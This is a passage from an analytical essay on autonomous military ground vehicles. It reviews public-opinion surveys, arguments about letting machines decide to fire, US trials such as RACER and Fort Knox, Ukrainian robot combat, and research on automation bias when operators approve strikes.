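The article *Algorithmic Aversion?* comes closer to the moral question because its experiment varied the danger to civilians. In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander could use either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Without further information, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. When respondents read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, to roughly 13 percent of respondents. When they read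 that the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, to roughly 60 percent. A wider gap in risk produced no significant further increase, so some people still preferred a human pilot even when the remote-controlled drone was considerably more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents.

The promise that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. A separate group of 300 people, who were told nothing about accuracy, guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55 percent of the time and the remote-controlled one 37 percent. Much of the initial opposition may therefore rest on a belief that autonomous drones make more errors, and evidence could change that belief.

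In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China and found that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction is common among Americans but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

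The largest of these surveys suggests that a speaker may gain more by choosing which function to talk about than by choosing a name for the machine. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from planning evacuation routes to destroying enemy units "without human intervention". That last use had the least support in every country. People drew few distinctions among most of the others, and the best predictor of their support was whether they thought AI was good for society in general. A talk about driving through rubble therefore describes a use that the public finds easier to accept, whether or not the speaker intends this.

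None of these experiments tested the terms "teammate", "aided" or "mobile intelligent entity". They also don't show how the Arlington audience would have reacted, since officers and contractors know more about weapons than the average respondent and have more at stake.

### Fewer dead soldiers

Carpenter's survey also asked people to explain their views in their own words. According to Good Authority, supporters of autonomous weapons constantly cited the national interest and the need to protect "our troops", and hardly ever gave humanitarian reasons. The Army's researchers argue similarly. Osteen called soldiering "the most dangerous profession on Earth" and thought researchers had a responsibility to make it safer.

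In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) add that one soldier could do the work of many, which might let a government avoid introducing conscription. Milani applies this idea to an infantry section of eight. Four people would supervise about 20 armed robots, two would handle maintenance and ammunition, and two would command the section and maintain its communications. All eight would stay in a secure area while the robots attacked. He would also use robots for the first wave of a landing on a defended beach.

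Taking people out of the attack would save some of their lives, but remote control would also keep soldiers out of reach, so this isn't a reason to let machines decide when to fire. Autonomy lets the same number of people use more machines, as Rowland and Hester argued for the brigade. Milani thinks a person supervising five robots can do little else, even when software handles the basic functions. But software could drive the robots and leave the firing decisions to the four supervisors. That would still protect the section, although the supervisors might not keep up in a fight with many targets.

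The main objection is that wars become easier to start when a country's own soldiers don't die in them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this holds even if the machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. If autonomous forces halved the deaths in each war but governments fought more than twice as many wars, more people would die overall. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect that opponents who cannot inflict losses on a robot army will turn to terrorism and attacks on civilians, and that journalists will find it harder to see what happens where few people are present. They would require a significant human presence on the battlefield.

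A defender of the machines can answer that a country under attack hasn't chosen its war. Milani is considering Australians fighting a mostly automated enemy, and it would be strange to ask them to accept more deaths to keep their government cautious. The evidence for the objection is also thin. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh used survey experiments to study how combat drones affect American opinion and found "important but nuanced effects", but opinion is only one of the things that lead a government into war. I expect some effect in a powerful country that fights abroad by choice, but nobody has shown that it would be large enough to offset the lives saved. Remote-controlled weapons would also have this effect, so the objection applies more to removing soldiers than to automating the decision to fire.

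Another worry, which Milani takes seriously, is that the danger moves from soldiers to civilians. If a robot is poor at identifying targets, he would leave it unarmed, give it only non-lethal weapons, or use it only where there are no civilians. He also wants the early armed models to be small, probably between 20 and 100 kilograms, and lightly armed, so that a mistake does limited damage. The tree-line case shows how easily the restriction to places without civilians can fail. The commander there doesn't know about the farmer, and could have sent the vehicles honestly believing the field was empty.

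### Arkin's claim that machines could obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the danger to civilians rather than increase it. As Milani summarizes his argument, machines could obey international humanitarian law better than people do because they have no instinct to survive. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes or make terrible mistakes out of fear, guilt or a desire for revenge. A robot has none of these feelings, and could also process new information without the distortions that stress causes. *Algorithmic Aversion?* adds that a machine need not shoot first to protect itself, so in doubtful cases it can hold its fire until the doubt is resolved.

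The best humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is that they can hold fire when a frightened soldier might shoot. If a farmer in a tree line suddenly stands up with a tool in his hand, a soldier 20 meters away may kill him. A vehicle can wait, and if waiting proves to be a mistake, the army loses a vehicle.

However, this argument holds only if the vehicle can detect when its identification of a target is uncertain. Image recognition software has few battlefield examples to learn from, and Milani warns that its answer in an unfamiliar situation may be completely inappropriate. If the software labels the tool as a rifle with high confidence, its lack of fear does not protect the farmer. *Algorithmic Aversion?* concluded that, with the technology of the early 2020s, no system could tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as a human. It also warned that a machine may repeat an error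 for a long time because it doesn't detect the error.

Arkin's argument also compares the machine with a soldier who is in danger. But a remote operator in Milani's secure area isn't in danger, and can wait as long as the machine can. The machine keeps some advantages over that operator, such as freedom from anger and fatigue, but loses the one the argument mainly relies on.

Arkin and Sukhatme list the protection of noncombatants among the serious concerns that "remain unaddressed". Arkin also acknowledges the objection that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for war. Milani says that lawful use also depends on whether commanders respect the law, because even a perfectly obedient machine would carry out whatever orders they gave it.

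### Jammed links

The case for autonomy when communications fail is strongest for movement. A vehicle that stops whenever it loses its signal is an easy target and may block the road for everyone behind it. Milani says that, as a matter of principle, robots should not depend on their communications. He adds that supervision takes a lot of bandwidth, because a person needs to see what the robot sees in order to intervene.

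Coffman wanted to solve the bandwidth problem by having the robot identify targets and send a message as short as "a tweet" with the type, number and location of the vehicles. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his promise that a human always looks at the sensor image. On a badly jammed network, the message may get through when the image does not. The person receiving it would then be approving the software's description of a target without being able to check it. The Army could insist on the image, but then it would need the bandwidth that the short message was supposed to save.

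The objection to letting a vehicle use force on its own when it loses its link is that the loss doesn't make it any better at the judgments a person had been making. An enemy who can jam the radio may also be trying to deceive the cameras, so the vehicle could be acting alone just when its perception is least reliable. It could instead withdraw, hide or hold its fire. Milani mentions relays, satellites and backup links that don't use radio, all of which make a complete loss of contact less likely.

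Advocates reply that if a force holds its fire when jammed, the enemy can defeat it by jamming. This is a serious military disadvantage, and anyone who wants a person to approve each shot should admit it. But armies already accept similar disadvantages when they forbid soldiers to fire at people they cannot identify. The jamming argument does not establish that the disadvantage outweighs the need for human approval where civilians may be present.

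### Speed

Speed can mean how fast a vehicle crosses the ground or how fast a weapon reacts to a threat. Kott's complaint that remote driving is slow concerns the first, and it is a good reason to let software steer. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Milrem has sought more autonomy for its THeMIS ground vehicle partly to speed up weapon reactions.

The second kind matters most against incoming rockets, because no person could approve each interception in time. The objection is that a machine acting too fast for people to follow will also make mistakes before they can intervene. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites several incidents in which the Patriot air defense system misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and warns that machine speed could cause a crisis to escalate when neither side intended it. Patriot's errors are a fair warning for ground combat because air defense suits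 machines unusually well. The sky contains far fewer objects than a village, and an air defense system doesn't have to recognize when someone is trying to surrender.

In ground combat against people, the case for speed also conflicts with Arkin's argument. Arkin's robot protects civilians because it can wait before firing, while the case for speed requires it to shoot before the enemy does. An army could program its vehicles either way, but it can't claim the full benefit of both, because a vehicle that fires as soon as it detects a weapon loses the ability to wait that was supposed to make it more lawful than a soldier.

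A force can tolerate losing one vehicle, but if its vehicles always wait for a human decision, it may lose all of them to an enemy whose vehicles don't wait. How often that would happen depends on how long the human decision takes compared with the rest of the fight, such as finding the enemy and getting into position. If those steps take minutes, saving two seconds at the end will rarely decide the outcome, though it might against another fast machine at close range.

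### Rivals will do it anyway

Lieutenant General Eric Wesley of Army Futures Command made this argument in 2019 when he asked whether the Army should "wrestle with the problem now" or let other powers bring artificial intelligence to the battlefield first. He had some grounds for concern. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are critical of these weapons, wrote in 2024 that China and Russia had set a target of 2028 to 2030 for starting to automate their armed forces on a large scale.

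Milani states the argument more precisely. He asks whether remotely operated systems beat crewed ones, and whether fully automated systems beat remotely operated ones. If both are true, each side does best to build autonomous weapons whatever the other does, and a side that refuses is at a serious disadvantage.

This reasoning is valid, but it may lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts sensibly and both end up worse off. If both armies automate, neither gains an edge, and both have less control over their weapons. The same reasoning can therefore support an agreement to limit the weapons, but compliance would be hard to check. Coffman thought a robot that waited for human approval could also fire without it, so an inspector might not be able to tell from the vehicle which way its owner meant to use it.

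Milani's second premise is also unproven, and his own paper gives reasons to doubt it for the near future. He expects "crippling limitations in target discrimination" to prevent armies from deploying many heavily armed robots. He also lists cheap ways to fight them, including wire, ditches, smoke, netting, grenade launchers, jamming, and camouflage patterns designed to fool image recognition. Retreating can also help, because robots break down, get stuck, and run out of power. An army facing autonomous weapons might do better to spend its money on these countermeasures than on similar weapons of its own.

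The appeal to rivals still persuades people. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that when Americans heard that their adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology, their moral qualms "go away". But the right response to a rival's program depends on which functions the rival has automated. A rival's faster self-driving vehicles are a reason to build faster vehicles, but they justify giving up human approval of each shot only if the rival's weapons win because nobody has to approve their shots.

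## What have tests and combat shown so far?

Most of the public evidence on ground autonomy comes from American trials and the war in Ukraine, and little of it shows vehicles driving themselves in combat. The American vehicles drive themselves but have faced enemies only in exercises, and people steer nearly all of the UGVs that Ukraine uses in combat.

### How RACER's software perceives the ground

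The most important American program is DARPA's Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), which began in 2021. Its manager, Stuart Young, had wanted robots to become teammates. DARPA sought software that engineers could load onto any vehicle with suitable sensors and electronic controls. The software had to drive cross-country at least as fast as a human, without GPS or a route mapped in advance.

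RACER's first experiment consisted of more than 40 runs of two miles each on six desert courses, at up to 20 miles per hour, according to Army Technology. The first runs with nobody aboard took place in March 2023, with a safety operator following in a chase vehicle (DARPA, *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test*, 2023). A year later, the same software was driving the RACER Heavy Platform, a 12-ton tracked vehicle 20 feet long (DARPA, *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*, 2024).

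The vehicle builds a map from its sensors as it moves, and its software predicts what lies beyond the ground it can see, based on what it has learned about terrain. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares this to a driver who doesn't brake at the top of a hill because roads usually continue on the other side. These predictions allow the vehicle to go faster, since without them it would have to creep up to every crest. The software also tracks how uncertain its predictions are, and the vehicle is supposed to slow down when the scene doesn't match them, as a driver does on seeing a badly parked car and a cluster of traffic cones, even without knowing what has happened.

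This works well on ground that nobody has tampered with, where a hill usually continues as expected. On defended ground, somebody may have dug a ditch behind the crest to exploit that expectation. Kott listed hidden pits among the traps his vehicles would have to anticipate, and DARPA does not report testing the software against people who were trying to mislead it. Natural obstacles also remain a challenge. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, a Romanian report that relays Business Insider, mentions sand, rocks and extreme heat as problems in the desert.

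Young says engineers can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks, which would be very useful to a unit sent somewhere unfamiliar. Faster retraining also makes Kott and Stump's worry about testing more pressing, because the software driving a vehicle into battle might be one day old. DARPA doesn't explain how anyone would check it in that time.

### A minefield and a mock war

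Engineers clearing a lane through a minefield usually work where the enemy can see and shoot them. In October 2025, the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used the RACER Heavy Platform for part of that job at Fort Hood, Texas. The vehicle towed an M58 line charge, which uses a rocket to pull a long string of explosives across the mines. The blast then opens a path. Janes reported that soldiers began rehearsing on October 1 for a demonstration at the end of the month, and that the vehicle had never managed to tow a trailer before.

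DARPA treats the vehicle as autonomous. Davis (2025), in the text accompanying the Army video *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, calls it "semi-autonomous" and says it carried the 1,000-pound charge over rugged terrain to its firing point. The difference may be loose wording, or soldiers may have done some of the driving. DARPA does not say how often anyone intervened or who set off the charge. Not knowing who set it off matters less than it would for a gun, because the vehicle had no target to recognize, and somebody presumably chose the lane beforehand.

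The trial at Fort Irwin, California, in November 2025 was harder. Army units go to the National Training Center there to fight mock battles against a resident opposing force. That force's reconnaissance squadron, from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance tasks. The vehicles, built on a Polaris off-road buggy and fitted with surveillance sensors, drove themselves. Young said human scouts would otherwise have to go 12 or 15 kilometers into enemy territory. DARPA quotes Sergeant First Class Gavin Ros as saying the system was "working very well for what we need it to".

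In this test, at least, the other side was trying to win. But DARPA didn't publish how far the vehicles drove, how often they got stuck, or whether the visiting unit spotted them. Detection matters because a scout vehicle that drives well and reaches the right hill has still maneuvered badly if the enemy watched it for two kilometers on the way.

In a live demonstration, robots from Johns Hopkins APL and the Army Research Laboratory had to reach an objective undetected, and they succeeded, according to APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors*. In a second phase, robots patrolled an area and assessed battle damage with little human help. The demonstration is the most direct evidence that software can make the kind of movement decision Kott had in mind. But the account comes from the developer and omits how many attempts the robots made and how hard the opposing side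 was looking.

### Fort Knox, October 2026

An Army test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on October 15, 2026, raised the problem of weapons for RACER's technology. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops to find an enemy. The organizers chose Fort Knox partly because its terrain resembles Europe's.

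The fullest account is Okdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish report based on an article by the Army's Eric Pilgrim. The trial used four vehicles from Overland AI, three of them carrying drones. Photo captions identify the drones as single-use attack models made by Anduril, an American arms company. Events went roughly as follows:

1. Satellite images produced a simulated warning of a threat, and an operator assigned the vehicles a mission. To set a route, the operator only had to mark a grid over a passable corridor.
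2. One vehicle drove ahead along a track, searching for targets, while the other three waited.
3. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target and stopped to await orders.
4. Two of the waiting vehicles advanced to cover it.
5. A simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away on a nearby hill.
6. The last vehicle moved up as the lead vehicle came over the crest.

In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, Jason Gregory of DARPA said the robots' movement and detections were all autonomous, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". Under the Defense Department's directive, this looks like a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target.

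The operator received each detection as an image cropped from the robot's view. This is considerably better than the tweet-length message Coffman had proposed, because a person can check the software's label against the picture. But cropping removes the surroundings, so a picture of a vehicle on a hillside may leave out the people standing next to it. If the target were a man with a rifle, the operator might also need the previous minute of video to see whether the man had already been hit.

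It is less clear who made the tactical decisions. Gregory called all the movement autonomous, but the lead vehicle had stopped to wait for orders. The published accounts don't establish whether the software decided that two vehicles should come up in support or the operator told them to. Kott's concept depends on the difference, since deciding to support a halted scout is maneuver, while following a track uphill is mostly driving.

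The news reports also conflict on smaller points. Tom's Hardware attributes the request for the trial to "European allies". Digi24 reports that the target was a closed box with a drone inside, while Okdiario reports that the box was on the lead vehicle. I would trust Okdiario here because it follows the Army's article closely and the photo captions support it.

The trial was a demonstration for about two dozen military and government visitors. According to Okdiario, the team had previously tested only separate pieces and their integration, at company sites, so completing the full sequence from satellite image to ground target was a real advance. The Army published no figures for hits, misses or reaction times. One simulated rocket is not enough to measure how often the software mistakes a tractor for a personnel carrier, and neither Okdiario nor Tom's Hardware mentions jamming or civilians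 on the range. DARPA scheduled another trial for December 2026, mainly to get soldiers' opinions of the vehicles.

### Breaching exercises and the first purchases

Meanwhile, Army units were trying UGVs in their own exercises, usually to break through obstacles. On April 13, 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division attacked an enemy-held position at a training center in Louisiana before sending in any riflemen. News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026) recounts the attack from Breaking Defense's reporting. Some drones struck bunkers, machine-gun nests, wire and jammers, while others dropped smoke. Two UGVs packed with explosives then destroyed the remaining mines and wire. The brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said his soldiers had hit every target by the time the riflemen arrived, using 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of explosive.

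This was maneuver in the Army's sense, but it didn't demonstrate much autonomy. Soldiers operated at least one of the two UGVs, a Hunter Wolf, and it is unclear how much of the driving its software did. People also made Bell's plan. The brigade used AI to process 25,000 battlefield reports, but Bell found large language models poor at developing courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This is one officer's experience with whatever system his brigade had, but it is a discouraging sign for the planning agent that Kott envisaged.

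Overland AI (2026) reports that two of its own vehicles took part in an exercise in Morocco from April 20 to May 8. One carried a remotely operated weapon station and gave covering fire while the other worked alongside soldiers on foot, clearing wire with an explosive line. Both crossed ground with berms, ditches and minefields. The company says the vehicles maneuvered autonomously and that soldiers learned to plan missions for several of them within hours. It does not say who aimed the gun or approved its fire. The weapon station's name suggests remote control, in which case the vehicle drove itself but a soldier fired the gun by radio.

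A vehicle in the same exercise laid a defensive barrier of XM204 munitions, which attack passing vehicles. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes mines, so under it the vehicle was laying autonomous weapons. The munitions would keep sensing targets after the vehicle left, however closely soldiers had supervised the drive.

At Fort Bragg, North Carolina, an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0 combined autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms and a turret for shooting down drones. Military Times reports that a person had to authorize the use of the turret's weapon. In July 2026, the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields while the enemy is watching and shooting. An assessment is due in early 2027.

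The first purchases are more modest than the demonstrations. Military Times' *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps ordered "about a dozen" vehicles from Overland AI, for delivery in roughly nine months. They will first carry supplies for a mobile air defense unit. Byron Boots, the company's chief executive, presents the contract as proof that the armed forces have moved beyond experiments. That seems fair for supply runs, but the Marines aren't yet buying a vehicle that decides where to fight.

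### The Robotic Combat Vehicle and the 13 soldiers

The Army once planned to buy in quantity a fighting UGV, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which would carry weapons and sensors ahead of crewed armor while soldiers controlled it from another vehicle. Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* describes a month of trials at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four stand-ins built on the hull of the M113, an old troop carrier. The following year, according to the U.S. Army's *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*, Army engineers tested protected radio links for teleoperating the vehicles. The early program therefore depended on radio links that an enemy would jam.

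The Army canceled the Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025 during a wider reorganization. Its leaders argued that an expensive vehicle made little sense if a cheap drone could destroy it. Because this objection is about price, better software would address it only by helping the vehicle survive longer or cost less. The Marines' contract comes to about $1.7 million per vehicle if it covers only the vehicles, so the objection could also apply to these newer machines, at least once they carry more than supplies.

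Robotic combat vehicles survived in a simulation study that the Army Research Laboratory published on September 30, 2026. For two weeks, 13 soldiers used computers to operate a formation of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's Future Vertical Lift program, and shared "launched effects", which are small drones released from a larger platform. They faced an opposing force controlled by people, under contested conditions.

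According to Military Times, the researchers found that the formation adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating. The soldiers' subjective workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. These results are encouraging for Rowland and Hester's idea of mixed teams. But subjective workload is how hard people feel they are working, and they can feel comfortable while overlooking things. This is one reason operator load matters for approving fire.

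The study also leaves out most of the problems RACER set out to solve, because a simulation includes failures such as a vehicle losing a track in mud only if someone programs them in. Its thirteen soldiers and two ground robots were a much smaller force than a brigade with hundreds of robots. Military Times does not report who approved the simulated shots, and it stresses that the study did not demonstrate autonomous maneuver by an operational brigade. Another study by the laboratory, on reconnaissance and screening, listed trust, communications, shared understanding and cognitive load as problems that still need research.

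### Ukraine

Besides carrying supplies and the wounded, some of Ukraine's UGVs fight. Three of the best-known fights involved an assault, a capture and a defense.

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and drones instead of infantry. Some of the ground robots had machine guns and others laid or cleared mines. The attack showed that machines could perform several tasks in one assault, but people at control stations operated the robots remotely and coordinated the tasks.

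In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade said it had taken a fortified position in the Kharkiv region and captured the Russians inside without exposing its own infantry. Drones and explosive-laden UGVs struck first. As another robot approached, the surviving soldiers held up a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender, and a drone guided them to Ukrainian lines. Human operators were steering the machines, so one of them could read the message and hold off the next explosion. Software that recognized only soldiers and bunkers would have classified both as valid targets. None of the American trials included a comparable signal of surrender.

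In defense, Ukraine's Third Army Corps reported that a single UGV with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days, returning every couple of days for ammunition and maintenance. It replaced the soldiers who would have sat in the trench, but a remote operator controlled it, kept watch and made the decisions.

All three accounts come from the units that did the fighting, which have good reasons to publicize success. Video can confirm that a surrender happened, but outsiders can't learn from it how many vehicles bogged down, lost their signal or were hit on the way in earlier attempts. It is also hard to verify independently who held which trench afterward. On autonomy, however, the units' accounts fit the judgment of Rowland and Hester, who have no stake in those battles.

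These fights slightly weaken the argument that vehicles need autonomy because jamming defeats remote control. If jamming always did, none of these fights could have happened. But they don't show that remote control would work in every sector or with hundreds of vehicles at once, and a brigade's videos are least likely to show its failures.

### Which functions have worked in the field

The table compares who performed the main functions. "Not stated" refers to the accounts by DARPA, News Anyway and Overland AI.

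| Trial or fight | Driving | Route and position | Recognizing targets | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood, October 2025 | Machine; "semi-autonomous" in the Army's wording | Not stated | No target to recognize | Not stated (line charge) |
| Fort Irwin, November 2025 | Machine | Soldiers set the task; the rest not stated | Not stated | Surveillance only |
| Louisiana, April 2026 | Soldiers operated at least one UGV | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
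| Morocco, spring 2026 | Machine, according to its maker | Soldiers set the task; the rest not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fort Knox, October 2026 | Machine | Operator marked the corridor; machine found its way | Machine detected, person checked | Person (simulated) |
| Three fights in Ukraine | Person | Person | Person | Person |

The evidence is strongest for driving. Several kinds of vehicle have crossed rough ground by themselves, over several years and with ordinary soldiers giving them tasks. An army would still want to know how many kilometers they cover between failures and how they perform against an enemy who digs traps for them.

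There is less evidence that robots can choose routes and positions. The robots in the Johns Hopkins demonstration found a concealed way to their objective, and the Fort Knox vehicles took up supporting positions, possibly on their own. Neither group had to hold its position or find a better one under fire.

Sensors have worked on moving vehicles, and at Fort Knox the software detected and tracked targets well enough for an operator to act. Without published error rates, nobody outside the program can say how well it would do against camouflage. Recognizing a vehicle on a firing range is also weak evidence that the software could recognize a farmer or a man who has just dropped his rifle.

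Allocating fire has hardly been tested. The Fort Knox accounts describe one simulated rocket and one target hit, so the vehicles did not have to divide several targets among several weapons. Where the accounts identify who fired, it was a person. Coffman may well have been right that a machine could fire without a person, but these trials and battles provide no measure of how often it would choose the wrong target.

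## How does autonomous movement shape the decision to fire?

At Fort Knox, a human operator decided whether to shoot, but could only accept or reject a cropped picture of one object. The operator had not picked out that object from the rest of the hillside or chosen the camera's position. A person can approve every shot this way and still decide little, because the machine's movements and software have already determined most of the decision.

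*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) describes a search experiment without weapons that compared human-robot teams with robots exploring by themselves, over 16 missions in real surroundings. Even in the autonomous runs, operators had to confirm the objects that the robots reported, but they were not allowed to correct a wrong label or location, even when the robot's own images showed the mistake. That restriction made sense in an experiment meant to measure the robots alone. If an armed force used the same confirmation step, the person in the loop would contribute almost no judgment.

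Suppose first that nobody jams the link in the tree-line case. The eight vehicles cross the field, and the operator at the command post must approve every shot.

### The route fixes the view

Software that plans a stealthy route looks for ground the enemy cannot see, but a ditch that hides a vehicle from the trees also hides much of the trees from the vehicle. Suppose the vehicles approach along a ditch on the left. Their cameras, pointing up through undergrowth, show helmets, rifle barrels and a man holding something long. The man is a farmer, and the tractor that would explain his presence is on a track to the right. No camera is pointing there, so the operator can study each picture carefully without learning that there is a farm.

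Radio coverage also affects what the operator can see. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, point out that robots may have to move to places where their signals get through, while limiting the chance that the enemy detects them. A vehicle might stop behind a barn because reception is good there, and the operator would then see only what is visible from that spot.

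An army can give people more say over the route. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical UGV that has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers the commander a fast but exposed route, a partly covered track through trees, and a well-hidden route that is steep and slow, with estimates of travel time, detection risk, energy use and breakdowns. The commander picks the track. This is a real decision about movement, but for an armed vehicle the list omits important information about what each route would leave unseen. No planner can predict a farmer nobody knows about, but it could shade the ground the cameras will never cover. A commander who saw the shading might send one vehicle to the right.

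### The position creates the threat

If an autonomous vehicle stops 40 meters from trees where soldiers are hiding, they will probably shoot at it or run. If they shoot, the operator receives an urgent request to authorize fire, because the vehicle may not last another half minute. Had it stopped 400 meters away, the same soldiers might have stayed hidden, and the operator might have had several minutes to look. The urgency is real once the shooting starts, but it results from the vehicle's position, which nobody at the command post chose.

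Young and Kott list changing the behavior of enemies and noncombatants among the effects that robots can have, and even an unarmed robot can do this by being present. They also suggest that robots could deliberately draw fire to reveal a concealed enemy. This is tactically attractive because it risks a machine instead of a scout, but it means that a decision to move can provoke the hostile act that then justifies shooting back. A robot's movement can also make civilians look more like combatants. For example, a farmer who sees an armed vehicle climb out of a ditch may run for the trees or crouch behind a log.

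Human soldiers also draw fire by where they stand, but a sergeant who has led a squad up to a tree line has watched the approach and knows why the squad is there. The operator of eight vehicles may not see the scene until the request to fire arrives.

### The software picks what reaches the operator

Recognition software has to choose which objects to show the operator, because nobody could look at everything eight vehicles record. In a hypothetical case, 20 of 1,000 objects are targets, and the software finds 95 percent of the targets but wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It therefore flags 19 targets and 49 other objects, so only about 28 percent of the operator's 68 alarms are correct.

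Software described as 95 percent accurate can thus be wrong in nearly three alarms out of four, because targets are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same software would produce 190 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 83 percent of its alarms would be right. A good result on a range full of targets is weak evidence of how reliable the alarms will be on a farm with a few soldiers in it.

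The operator can reject the 49 false alarms but can't do anything about the target the software missed, or about the 931 objects it correctly discarded, one of which might be the tractor. An operator who sees only alarms will see civilians only when the software has mistaken them for targets, and so may not know that other civilians are nearby. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an ethics article about drones that accompany fighter pilots, raises the related concern that if software rapidly supplies a list of targets, a busy pilot may not notice that one of them is really a civilian aircraft.

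### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can make people accept a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

The recent experiment closest to this problem gives some grounds for optimism. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent.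 In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

People also err by ignoring good advice. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, although this measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer. More human control would not have prevented the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner, a case Kahn and colleagues cite, because the crew of the USS Vincennes fired after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

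The cadets' result covers only the easier aircraft, where the picture had enough detail to check the advice. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice what a system fails to flag. An operator may be unable to check a system's advice about a man half hidden by a tree, and the man may never appear on the screen.

People do much worse when they can't check a machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people sets of eight images in about five seconds, each image marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was. A humanlike robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and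 reversed the decision to kill in 61.9 percent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. They deferred even though the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants who deferred had been less confident initially. This was a memory test, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not model how armed forces identify targets.

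Of the 49 false alarms, an operator who accepted wrong labels at the cadets' adjusted rate would let through about four, while one who gave in as often as Holbrook's participants would let through about 29. These figures apply rates from two experiments and are not forecasts, but the difference between them suggests that the operator's ability to check the picture may matter more than their right to refuse.

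Expertise gives some protection against automation bias, but it is unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task like their real work, and several of the studies that found it used paid online participants who had little reason to try hard. An operator who may kill someone has more reason to check the system's suggestion, if there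 is time.

Better software won't necessarily solve this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Software that is usually wrong, like the system whose alarms were correct 28 percent of the time, may instead lead operators to dismiss even true alarms.

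In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve their performance when they were alert. With the cues, their detection didn't get worse as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. That misplaced confidence would be dangerous in a tired operator approving shots.

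### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

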